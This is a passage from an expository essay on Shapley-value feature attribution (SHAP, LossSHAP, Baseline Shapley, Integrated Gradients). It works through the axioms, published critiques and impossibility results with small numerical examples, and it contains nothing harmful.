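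The new elements in 2017 were Lundberg and Lee's claim that competing methods belonged to one family and the code they released with their paper. The claim gave LIME users a reason to switch, because it made LIME look like a Shapley method with badly chosen weights. KernelSHAP could explain any model with fewer evaluations than earlier sampling methods needed. TreeSHAP followed in 2018. It uses the structure of tree-based models, a common choice for tabular data, so its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem instead of doubling with each new feature. By 2020, the SHAP package was familiar enough that researchers studied how working data scientists used it. This sequence suggests that the software and the claim of a single family did most to spread the method, while the theorem gave people a reason to trust it. That is an inference from dates, and no experiment has separated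 the causes.

Recent papers show that Shapley values are still widely used, though they give no usage figures. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call feature attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, and treat Shapley methods as one of its main families. Research from 2025 and 2026 also applies the formula beyond features, to web sources, passages of text and teams of language-model agents. But SHAP hasn't ended disagreement about how to explain a prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

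### One theorem, many Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem assumes a value function $u$, but an analyst starts with a model and must first construct $u$. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer any particular method, because different constructions give very different scores.

In the hospital example, our patient is over 70 and has had surgery, and the model predicts 12 days. We could fill in missing features with the values of one comparison patient instead of averaging over all patients. Sundararajan and Najmi call this *Baseline Shapley*.

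| Comparison | Its prediction | Score for age | Score for surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 or under, no surgery | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Over 70, no surgery | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 or under, surgery | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Over 70, surgery | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all patients | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms for its own value function, yet age's share of the credit ranges from none to all. Each row answers a sensible question. The second, for example, holds age fixed and explains why this patient will stay longer than another patient over 70. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom to choose the question useful. Someone refused a loan can't become younger, so it may be better to compare them with an applicant of the same age.

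With conditional removal, the axioms can hold for the value function without holding for the model. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $f(x, y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. Nearly all the data consists of the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. The input to explain is a very rare point, $(5, 5)$. Knowing that $x = 5$ identifies this point, so it moves the expected output from 2.5 to 25, as knowing $y$ does. The two features therefore split the difference of 22.5 equally, and $x$ gets 11.25. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because $x$ changes the value of a coalition, but it would mislead someone checking whether the model uses $x$.

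Sundararajan and Najmi say additivity (which they call linearity) fails in the same way, but their example doesn't show this. They add a second model, $x$, to the first, $y^2$. The feature $y$ gets 13.25 for the sum, although it got 22.5 for the first model and nothing for the second. But those separate scores come from explaining each model with only the feature it uses. With both features as players for both models, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The example does show that the scores depend on which features an analyst counts as players, even when the model doesn't use some of them.

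Fixing the comparison point doesn't restore uniqueness either when features are continuous, because they can change gradually and many methods then satisfy the four axioms. *Integrated Gradients*, for example, moves all the features in a straight line from the baseline to the input and credits each with the change it causes along the way. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $(5, 1)$, it gives 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216. Sundararajan and Najmi single out each method by adding further axioms. For Baseline Shapley, the main one is that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it can't lower the feature's score. For Integrated Gradients, it is that when the model depends only on the sum of the features, their scores are proportional to their values.

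The best reply is that other principles can narrow the choice of value function. Covert and colleagues treat $F(x_S)$ as an estimate of the label given only the features in $S$, and require all these estimates to obey the laws of probability. For a given data distribution, only conditional removal satisfies this requirement. This is a good reason to use conditional removal, but only for someone who wants $F$ to be such an estimate. An auditor who wants zero attribution for every feature the model ignores will reject it. The distribution must also still be chosen, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional removal can come arbitrarily close to Baseline Shapley under a suitably contrived distribution.

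### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

Kumar and colleagues criticize the axioms more directly. They point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, other rules become possible, including one that gives every feature that matters an equal share. For the linear model with two known faults, this rule would assign each feature a third of 2.5, or 0.83, whatever its coefficient. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for scores to mean anything when the model is itself a sum.

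They object that Shapley values are just as uninformative for other models. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so only the full coalition has any value, and every feature gets an equal share. At the input $(10, 0.1, 1)$ the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. Yet adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output to only 1.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it to 11.

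The score in this example doesn't predict the effect of a change, but additivity isn't the cause. The three features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency are enough to give each a score of 1/3. The equal division isn't a mistake, because all three features are needed for the output to differ from the average. The model's gradient is a better guide to the effect of a small change.

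Additivity is also useful in practice because it makes the average of many attributions equal to the attribution of the average prediction or loss. In the table of comparison patients, the average of the four scores for age is $(4 + 0 + 8 + 0)/4 = 3$, and for surgery it is $(6 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4$. These match the scores in the last row, where we averaged the predictions first and applied the formula once. Covert and colleagues use the same property to show that a feature's SAGE value, which explains loss over a dataset, is the average of its LossSHAP values, which explain loss on single examples. Without additivity, averaging the attributions for a thousand losses might not give the attribution for the average loss. This is a good reason to want the axiom, but not to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out or Banzhaf values, which also satisfy it.

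Kumar and colleagues also show that a redundant feature can change the scores. Suppose the hospital adds a second column that records the same age information. The copy changes no prediction, and under conditional removal it adds nothing to a coalition that already includes age. But surgery's score rises from 4 to 4.33, and age's total falls from 3 to 2.67, or 1.33 for each column. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for what is effectively the same model. Grouping the copies into one player solves this case, but correlated features are rarely exact copies, and someone has to decide what counts as one feature. Frye and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, which gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about those causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a limitation.

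### Do people explain things this way?

Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people divide credit as Shapley values do. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, and asked them to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when it comes first and the 3 it subtracts when it comes second. They told 52 others about three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned a dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. The Shapley division of the \$5 is 3, 2 and 0. In both studies the most common human answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods.

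These participants knew the rules of a small game and had been asked to divide a total. Kumar and colleagues doubt that people want a division at all. They cite research in psychology and philosophy which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened, and select a few causes instead of listing them all. SHAP contrasts the prediction with the average prediction, but there may be no real case with that prediction, and the person asking may have had a different contrast in mind. The Shapley value also averages contrasts over every possible order of the features, including contrasts that nobody would find interesting.

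One of their examples is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and carries either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by temperature, because no beetle grows long wings without it. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the credit conflicts with this preference. But for a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the preferred cause still gets most of the credit. Their objection does hold for a beetle with only one mutation, where temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each.

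Other critics start from *sufficient* sets of features, whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the smallest such sets and the Shapley values as two equally valid kinds of explanation. The smallest sufficient sets distinguish the two banks that get identical Shapley scores. Salary and savings are each sufficient alone at the bank that accepts either, but only the two together are sufficient at the bank that requires both. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and counts it as an error when a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction outscores a relevant one, which can happen even with exact Shapley values. But this is an error only if the scores were meant to measure that kind of relevance.

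Studies of users are more worrying. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent, yet relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These findings don't contradict Lundberg and Lee's, because people may divide credit much as Shapley did and still learn little from SHAP scores. To judge whether a prediction is correct, a person needs information about its error, which scores that divide the prediction don't contain.

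### Should every coalition size count equally?

The efficiency axiom forces the Shapley value to give each coalition size the same total weight. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) question the need for this constraint when the goal is only to rank features. Doubling every score would break efficiency but leave the ranking unchanged.

They judge a ranking by how quickly it recovers the prediction. They reveal the features one at a time, in descending order of absolute score, and add up the gaps between the restricted prediction and the full one at each step. A lower total is better. The Shapley value can fail this test with only two features. Suppose the baseline prediction is 0, the first feature alone takes it to 3, the second alone takes it to 1, and both together also give 1. The Shapley scores are 1.5 and $-0.5$, so the first feature ranks higher, although the second recovers the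 prediction exactly by itself. The leave-one-out scores are 0 and $-2$, which correctly rank the second feature first. Leave-one-out always gets the order right with two features, because the absolute size of a feature's score is the gap that remains when only the other feature is available.

Leave-one-out also did slightly better in a simulation with 100 equally correlated features, where its average total was 1.49, compared with 1.65 for Shapley. But it was harder to estimate, with an error of 9.23 compared with 6.16. WeightedSHAP, meant as a compromise, computes each feature's average contribution at every coalition size, tries several ways of weighting the sizes, and keeps the one that does best on a test the user chooses. In the simulation, this lowered the total to 0.77, with an estimation error of 7.90.

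Much of this success is guaranteed by the design, because Kwon and Zou included the Shapley weights among the candidates, so WeightedSHAP can't do worse than Shapley on the test it optimizes. Their accuracy results are stronger evidence, because they compare the restricted predictions with the true labels, which the optimization didn't use. On four regression and four classification datasets, WeightedSHAP reached good accuracy with fewer features than Shapley. For fraud detection, it reached an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) of 0.995 with 14 features, which the Shapley ranking never reached. The two tests are still closely related, since a ranking that recovers an accurate model's predictions with few features will usually also reach good accuracy with few features. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution.

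One argument for equal weights is that scores often serve as amounts. A hospital that wants to account for 7 extra days needs scores that add up to 7, which Kwon and Zou's other weightings don't guarantee. Choosing the weights to suit each prediction would also give up additivity, which any fixed weighting satisfies. If the weights vary between inputs, averaging the scores no longer gives the attribution of an average. Neither loss matters much to someone who needs only a short ranked list, and in that case Kwon and Zou's objection holds.

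All four axioms are conditions on how to divide $u$, and none of them refers to a model, a label or a dataset. For any quantity, they ensure that the scores account for the whole of it, that interchangeable features get equal scores, and that adding or averaging quantities adds or averages their scores. The hospital patient's scores for the prediction and for its squared error have opposite signs, yet both lists satisfy every axiom. Covert and colleagues' probability argument, if we accept it, settles only how to remove features. Whether to explain the prediction or its error depends on what someone wants to find out.

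## What do the Shapley values of one prediction measure?

A model's prediction for one input usually differs from its average prediction, and the Shapley values of the prediction divide this difference among the features. These are the SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee defined with conditional removal:

$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

They then simplify this in two steps. If the features are independent, marginal removal gives the same values. If the model is also linear, one run with each missing feature set to its mean is enough. The second shortcut fails for most nonlinear models. Suppose a model squares a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is 1, but its output for the average input is 0, so averaging outputs and using the mean input give different baseline predictions.

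### The linear case

Take any linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. With marginal removal, each missing feature contributes its average:

$$F(x_S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\, \mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, only its own term changes, from $w_i\, \mathbb{E}[X_i]$ to $w_i x_i$. The change is the same whichever features are already there, so the average over all orderings is also the same:

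$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

The score is the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. (Lundberg and Lee give the baseline prediction as $b$, which is right only if the terms $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ add up to zero. In general it is $b$ plus those terms.)

The linear model with two known faults has coefficients 2, 0.5 and 1, and all its features have mean 0. At the input $(1, -1, 1)$ the scores are therefore

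$$\phi_1 = 2 \times 1 = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5, \qquad \phi_3 = 1 \times 1 = 1,$$

which add up to the prediction of 2.5, since the baseline is 0.

The scores are in the units of the output, and changing the units of a feature doesn't affect them. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, its coefficient becomes a hundred times smaller and its distance from the mean a hundred times larger.

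Each score depends on both the model and the input. The coefficient of $X_2$ is positive, so raising $X_2$ raises the prediction, but its score is negative because its value here is below average. A feature whose value equals its mean scores 0, however large its coefficient.

### What the sign means

In a linear model, a positive score means that the feature's value raised the output from the baseline. In other models, it means that the feature's value raised the output on average over the orderings. Once the model is trained, neither the baseline nor the output depends on the true labels, so the sign of a score can't show whether the feature made the prediction better.

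This is why $X_3$ gets a score of 1 although it carries no information about $Y$. The score accurately describes the model, which adds 1 to this prediction because of $X_3$, but it doesn't indicate that the addition is a mistake.

In this example we know that the true average of $Y$ is $2X_1 + X_2$, so we can apply the same formula to it and compare the results.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
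| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores for the model's prediction | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Scores for the true average | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row divides the 1.5 by which the prediction is too high among the features. The model handles $X_1$ perfectly, although someone who had only the top row would suspect it of causing the overprediction, because it has the largest positive score. $X_2$ has a negative score but is responsible for a third of the excess, because the model should have used it to lower the prediction by 1 and lowered it by only 0.5. In practice nobody has the second row, so finding mistakes requires a target that uses the labels.

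### Probability or log-odds

A classifier's output can be a probability $p$ or the corresponding log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. It matters which one we explain, even though each determines the other. The baseline is an average, and the average log-odds is generally not the log-odds of the average probability.

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 20% risk of being readmitted. In the reference population, half the patients have a 1% risk and half have a 50% risk.

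| | Patient | Baseline | Total to divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.255 | −0.055 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −2.30 | +0.91 |

The scores add up to $-0.055$ on the probability scale, where the patient is at lower risk than the baseline, but to $+0.91$ on the log-odds scale, where the patient is at higher risk. The model and the population are the same, but log-odds stretch the differences between small probabilities, so the patients at 1% pull the baseline average down much further.

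The scale also affects how features interact. Suppose surgery and old age each multiply a patient's odds of readmission by 9. Each then adds 2.2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. But if the risk starts at 50%, the first feature added raises it to 90%, and the second raises it only to 98.8%. So the features are additive in log-odds but partly redundant in probability. Log-odds are more natural for understanding how a logistic model combines its inputs, and probabilities for making a decision that depends on the risk itself.

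### Which output?

If a classifier has only two classes, explaining one instead of the other just reverses every sign. With three or more, the choice matters more. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will next go home, to a rehabilitation clinic or to another ward, and age has these scores:

| Home | Rehabilitation | Another ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

A feature's scores add up to zero across the classes, because the probabilities add up to 1 for every coalition. Age scores $+0.20$ for rehabilitation and $+0.10$ for another ward, so its score for rehabilitation overstates how much it separates the two. To explain why the model gives rehabilitation a higher probability than another ward, we should use the difference between the two probabilities as the value function. By additivity, age then scores $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$.

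Some models predict several numbers, such as separate biological ages for a person's brain, heart and liver. Analysts usually calculate SHAP values for each output separately, and *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the axioms require this. The paper defines the value of each coalition as a list of numbers, one per output, and extends efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity to such lists. The only rule that satisfies all four axioms applies the ordinary Shapley formula to each output independently.

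Any game is a sum of simple games, each of which yields a fixed list of payoffs, one per output, only when every feature in some group is present. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the group. Symmetry gives every member of the group the same share, and efficiency makes that share the list of payoffs divided by the number of members. None of these steps moves payoff from one output to another, and additivity extends the result to all games, so each output is divided among the features separately. An analyst who wants a single score per feature must first combine the outputs into one number, such as a weighted average of the three ages, and the weights become part of what the scores explain.

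### The reference population

The baseline also depends on which inputs we average over, and changing it can change the scores. Suppose an analyst compares the input $(1, -1, 1)$ only with inputs for which $X_1$ averages 2, while the other means are still 0. By the linear formula, the score for $X_1$ changes from $+2$ to $2 \times (1 - 2) = -2$, and the other scores stay the same. The baseline is now 4, so the three scores add up to $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$, the prediction minus the baseline.

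Both scores for $X_1$ are correct, because its value is high relative to the original population and low relative to the new one. But a score of $-2$ is hard to interpret without knowing the reference population, so Sarpong and Commey include the reference in a ten-item checklist of what papers should report about their attributions.

### An example with videos

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, had to make all these choices when they studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their players are the frames of the video and the words of the question and answer options. To remove a frame they set its pixels to zero, and to remove a word they replace it with a blank. The model answers with a letter, and the value of a coalition is the *logit* of one letter, which is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Each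 letter has its own Shapley values, and the main results use those for the correct letter. (The label only selects which output to explain here. The target is still a prediction and not a loss.)

Logits have different scales in different models, so Pollard and Wray divide the scores for each question by the largest absolute score. This makes models comparable, but the rescaled scores no longer satisfy efficiency, because they don't add up to the change in the logit. They then calculate the shares of the total absolute score that come from the video, the question and the answer options. For FrozenBiLM, an early model, the shares were 9%, 33% and 58% on a dataset of first-person videos. They tested six models on samples of 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets, and video was under-represented for five of the models.

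The exception, VideoLLaMA3, received up to 180 frames, and many small scores can add up to a large share. Pollard and Wray also compared the average score per frame with the average score per word, and by that measure video was under-represented for all the models. They conclude that the models use video too little.

The results are good evidence that removing frames changes the correct letter's logit less than removing words does, but weaker evidence about how the models choose between answers. A frame that raised the logits of all the letters equally would get a positive score for the correct one, but it wouldn't affect the choice, which depends only on the differences between logits. Explaining the correct letter's logit minus the average of the others would remove this effect. Pollard and Wray also found that adding more answer options could increase the contribution of video, so the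 scores depend on the kind of test as well as the model.

### What would happen if the input changed?

People often want to use an attribution to predict the effect of a small change, such as whether a slightly higher $X_3$ would raise the prediction. For a linear model, they can do this by dividing a feature's score by the feature's value minus its mean, which gives the feature's coefficient. For $X_2$, this is $-0.5/(-1) = 0.5$. For more flexible models, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the scores can be no more useful than a random guess.

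The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, its terms for efficiency and for additivity across models. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, the two properties together give feature $j$ the score

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks. It further assumes that part of the reference population lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

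We can reproduce the problem by keeping $2X_1 + 0.5X_2$ in our linear model and replacing the term $X_3$ with one of the alternatives below. Each alternative averages 0 over the population, so the score for $X_3$ is the value of the new term at $X_3 = 1$.

| Third term | Score for $X_3$ | Slope at $X_3 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1.5X_3 - 0.5X_3^3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $2X_3 - X_3^3$ | 1 | −1 |
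| $X_3^3 - X_3$ | 0 | 2 |

The models in the top three rows all predict 2.5 with scores of 2, −0.5 and 1, but a small increase in $X_3$ raises one model's output, barely changes another's and lowers the third's. In the last row, $X_3$ has a score of 0, but the output is more sensitive to it than in any other row.

Suppose an auditor has only the scores and must decide whether raising $X_3$ would raise the output. The scores are identical for the models $X_3$ and $2X_3 - X_3^3$, so any deterministic rule gives the same answer for both and is right about only one of them. A random rule that answers "yes" with probability $q$ is right about the first model with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1 - q$, so its average success rate over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

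Completeness makes the scores uninformative here because it ties each score to an average over the whole reference population, while the slope depends only on the model near the input. A flexible model can combine any slope with any average. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to other tasks, including *recourse* (finding which features to change to get a better decision) and detecting features that a model shouldn't be using.

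The theorem is about what a person can learn from scores that have both properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim, since SHAP has both properties.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how much the problem matters in practice. It proves that models with the same scores and opposite behaviour exist, but not that training usually produces them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain their predictions with groups of features, raises a different objection, that it is unsurprising when a simple additive explanation fails on a highly non-linear model. It proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

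Neither point lets the auditor tell from the scores alone which kind of model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which is usually easy. To find out what a higher $X_3$ would do, we can run the model once more with $X_3 = 1.1$. With the term $2X_3 - X_3^3$, the prediction falls from 2.5 to about 2.37.

### An irrelevant feature can score higher

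Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticize SHAP for a different reason. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and a sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. They look for models in which an irrelevant feature gets a higher score than a relevant one.

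The simplest case comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. A model has two features, $A$ and $B$, each of which is 0 or 1:

| | $B = 0$ | $B = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A = 0$ | −2 | 2 |
| $A = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

(The paper prints −3 for the first output, but its formula gives −2.) We want to explain the output of 1 when both features are 1. When $A$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $B$ is, so $A$ is sufficient by itself and $B$ is irrelevant.

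If the four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only $A$ known, 1.5 with only $B$ known, and 1 with both known. $A$ raises the average by 0.5 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.5 if added second, so its score is 0. $B$ raises the average by 1 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if added second, so its score is 0.5. $B$ gets all the credit, even though changing $B$ to 0 would leave the prediction at 1, while changing $A$ to 0 would move it to 2.

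The scores satisfy all four axioms. $B$ isn't a dummy, because adding it to the empty coalition changes the value. Comparing with a single reference input doesn't solve the problem either. If both features are 0 in that input, $A$ scores 1 and $B$ scores 2.

The same thing happens with classifiers. The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) is a classifier with four features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and it would still be 0 if the first feature changed, so the first feature is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is 0.172, and the other three features have values of −0.120 each.

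One can defend these Shapley values. The average output over all 16 inputs is 3/16, and learning that the first feature is 0 doubles it to 3/8. So the first feature raises the expected output, away from the final prediction of 0, and the other three together lower it by more. The signs of the values reflect these opposite effects. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence on the grounds that the first feature plays no part in fixing the prediction at 0 or in changing it to 1.

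They also checked how common such cases are by going through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. This makes the problem sound more common than it is, since each function has 16 inputs and one is enough to count. Of about a million combinations of function and input, roughly 10% had the problem, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all in 0.16%. The problem therefore isn't rare among small functions, but most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike anything a person would train, so the results give little idea of how often it occurs in real models.

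Whether this is a fault depends on what SHAP is claimed to do. Marques-Silva and Huang point to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for features with no influence on the value of any coalition. A reader could easily take the claim to mean that changing a feature with a nonzero score would sometimes change this prediction, and the example with $A$ and $B$ shows that it might not. Their criticism of the wording is fair, even if the scores correctly divide the difference from the baseline.

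### Changing the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that using Shapley values for explanation was fundamentally flawed. Their later paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), attributes the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. It proposes replacing the average output with value functions that record whether the output stays the same, or close enough to the same, when only the features in the coalition are fixed.

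The strictest version of this idea gives a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, much as a group of voters either has enough votes to win or doesn't. In the example with $A$ and $B$, the coalitions that contain $A$ have value 1 and the others have value 0, so $A$ scores 1 and $B$ scores 0. More generally, an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so it always scores 0.

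The new scores solve the problem they were designed for, but they leave out most of what SHAP measures. In our linear model, any feature that isn't fixed can change the output by any amount, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. Only the full set of features is therefore sufficient, so each feature scores 1/3. The scores don't show that $X_1$ moved the prediction four times as far as $X_2$, or that the two features moved it in opposite directions. Sufficiency also has to hold for every possible input, including combinations of values that might never occur.

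The proposal is therefore better seen as a new target than as a correction of the old one. It divides a guarantee that the prediction stays the same among the features, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A bank that must show which facts were enough for a refusal might prefer the proposal, while a hospital that wants to account for seven extra days needs SHAP.

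### How people read the scores

Lundberg and Lee illustrate SHAP with a row of arrows, one for each feature, that lead from the baseline to the prediction. Readers can mistake these arrows for steps the model takes. The arrows follow one ordering of the features, while the scores are averages over all orderings. In the hospital example, age scores 3 days, although adding it to a coalition changes the output by either 2 or 4 days.

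One of the user studies in the previous section found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. We should expect this, because a participant who saw the scores 2, −0.5 and 1 would see the same plot whether the label was 2.5 or 1.

A more relevant test would show people a plot and ask what follows from it, such as whether raising a feature with a negative score would lower the prediction, which is not the case for $X_2$.

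## What do the Shapley values of the loss on one example measure?

SHAP values take no account of the label. LossSHAP does, because the value of a coalition is minus the loss of its prediction:

$$v(S) = -\ell\big(F(x_S), y\big)$$

A positive score therefore means that the feature made this prediction more accurate, on average over the orderings.

### From prediction scores to loss scores

For squared error, a short formula connects the two kinds of score when the features are independent and the model is a sum of functions of single features. In such a model, feature $i$ adds the same amount to the output, its SHAP value $a_i$, whichever features are already present. Let $b$ be the baseline prediction.

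Suppose feature $i$ joins a coalition whose output is $F$. The output becomes $F + a_i$, and the value of the coalition rises by

$$(y - F)^2 - (y - F - a_i)^2 = a_i\,(2y - 2F - a_i).$$

Only $F$ depends on the ordering. Each of the other features comes before $i$ in half of the orderings, so the average of $F$ is $b$ plus half the sum of their SHAP values. All the SHAP values together add up to $f(x) - b$, so those of the other features add up to $f(x) - b - a_i$. The average of $2F$ is therefore $b + f(x) - a_i$. When we substitute this, the two $a_i$ terms inside the bracket cancel:

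$$\phi_i = a_i\,\big(2y - b - f(x)\big)$$

The bracket is the same for every feature. It is twice the amount by which the label exceeds the midpoint between the baseline and the prediction. If the label is above the midpoint, features that raised the output get positive scores. If it is below, features that lowered the output get positive scores.

In the linear model with two known faults, the baseline is 0 and the prediction is 2.5, so the midpoint is 1.25. Here are the scores for three possible labels:

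| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Squared error, label 1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Squared error, label 1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Squared error, label 2.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Each lower row is a multiple of the first. So for a model of this kind, the label of a single example adds only one number to the information in the SHAP values, and it can't change which feature has the largest absolute score.

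Interactions between features can break this pattern. The model predicted a 12-day stay for the hospital patient, who stayed 8 days, so the bracket is $16 - 5 - 12 = -1$. With SHAP values of 3 for age and 4 for surgery, the formula gives loss scores of −3 and −4. The correct scores, worked out in the first section, are −4 and −3. Surgery's score is higher than the formula gives because surgery on its own moves the prediction exactly to the label.

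### Blame and credit from a single label

The noise in $Y$ has a standard deviation of 1, so labels of 1 and 1.5 are both ordinary outcomes for this input, yet switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every score. If the label is 1.5, $X_3$ gets a score of 0.5 for improving the prediction, although it has no bearing on $Y$. It gets this score because it pushed the output up and the label happened to be above the midpoint. Since the true average of $Y$ here is 1, the label is above the midpoint about 40% of the time.

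We can remove the luck by averaging the loss over all the labels that this input could have. Covert and colleagues list this average as a separate target, which the feature-selection method INVASE uses. The loss scores in the formula change linearly with $y$, so averaging them over the labels gives the scores for the average label, which is 1. Those scores are −1, 0.25 and −0.5. The model treats $X_1$ exactly right and underuses $X_2$, yet even without the noise, $X_1$ gets the most blame and $X_2$ gets some credit.

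It helps to follow $X_1$ into each coalition, with a label of 1:

| Already present | Output before | Output after | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which give −1. $X_1$ increases the loss only when $X_3$ is already included and has pushed the output up without justification. The loss depends on where the output ends up, so the feature that moves it past the label is blamed, whether or not that feature's own effect was a mistake.

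LossSHAP doesn't recover the division from the previous section, in which $X_1$ caused none of the overprediction, $X_2$ caused 0.5 and $X_3$ caused 1. LossSHAP compares the prediction with the baseline, not with a correct model's prediction, and one label isn't enough to find a model's mistakes.

A feature can have a negative score even when the model is perfect, so a negative score is not evidence that the model uses the feature wrongly. Suppose the model is the true function, $2X_1 + X_2$, and the label is 1, so that the prediction is 1 and the loss is zero. The SHAP values are 2 and −1, the bracket is $2 - 0 - 1 = 1$, and the loss scores are also 2 and −1. $X_2$ scores −1 even though the prediction would have been 2 without it. If $X_2$ joins first, it moves the output from 0 to −1, away from the label, which raises the loss by 3. If it joins second, it corrects the output from 2 to 1,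 which lowers the loss by only 1.

### When the two targets agree

The prediction and the loss give the same attribution, up to a constant factor, whenever the loss is linear in the output. If $-\ell(F, y) = c + kF$, where $c$ and $k$ may depend on the label but not on the coalition, then $c$ cancels from every marginal contribution and the loss scores are $k$ times the SHAP values. This holds for any model and any removal rule. For example, if a classifier's loss is one minus the probability it gives to the true class, then $k = 1$ and LossSHAP is SHAP applied to that probability.

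Absolute error is linear in the output when the label is above or below the outputs of all the coalitions. In the running example, these outputs range from −0.5 to 3. With a label of 4, any increase in the output reduces the error by the same amount, so the loss scores are 2, −0.5 and 1, identical to the SHAP values. With a label of −1, the signs are reversed.

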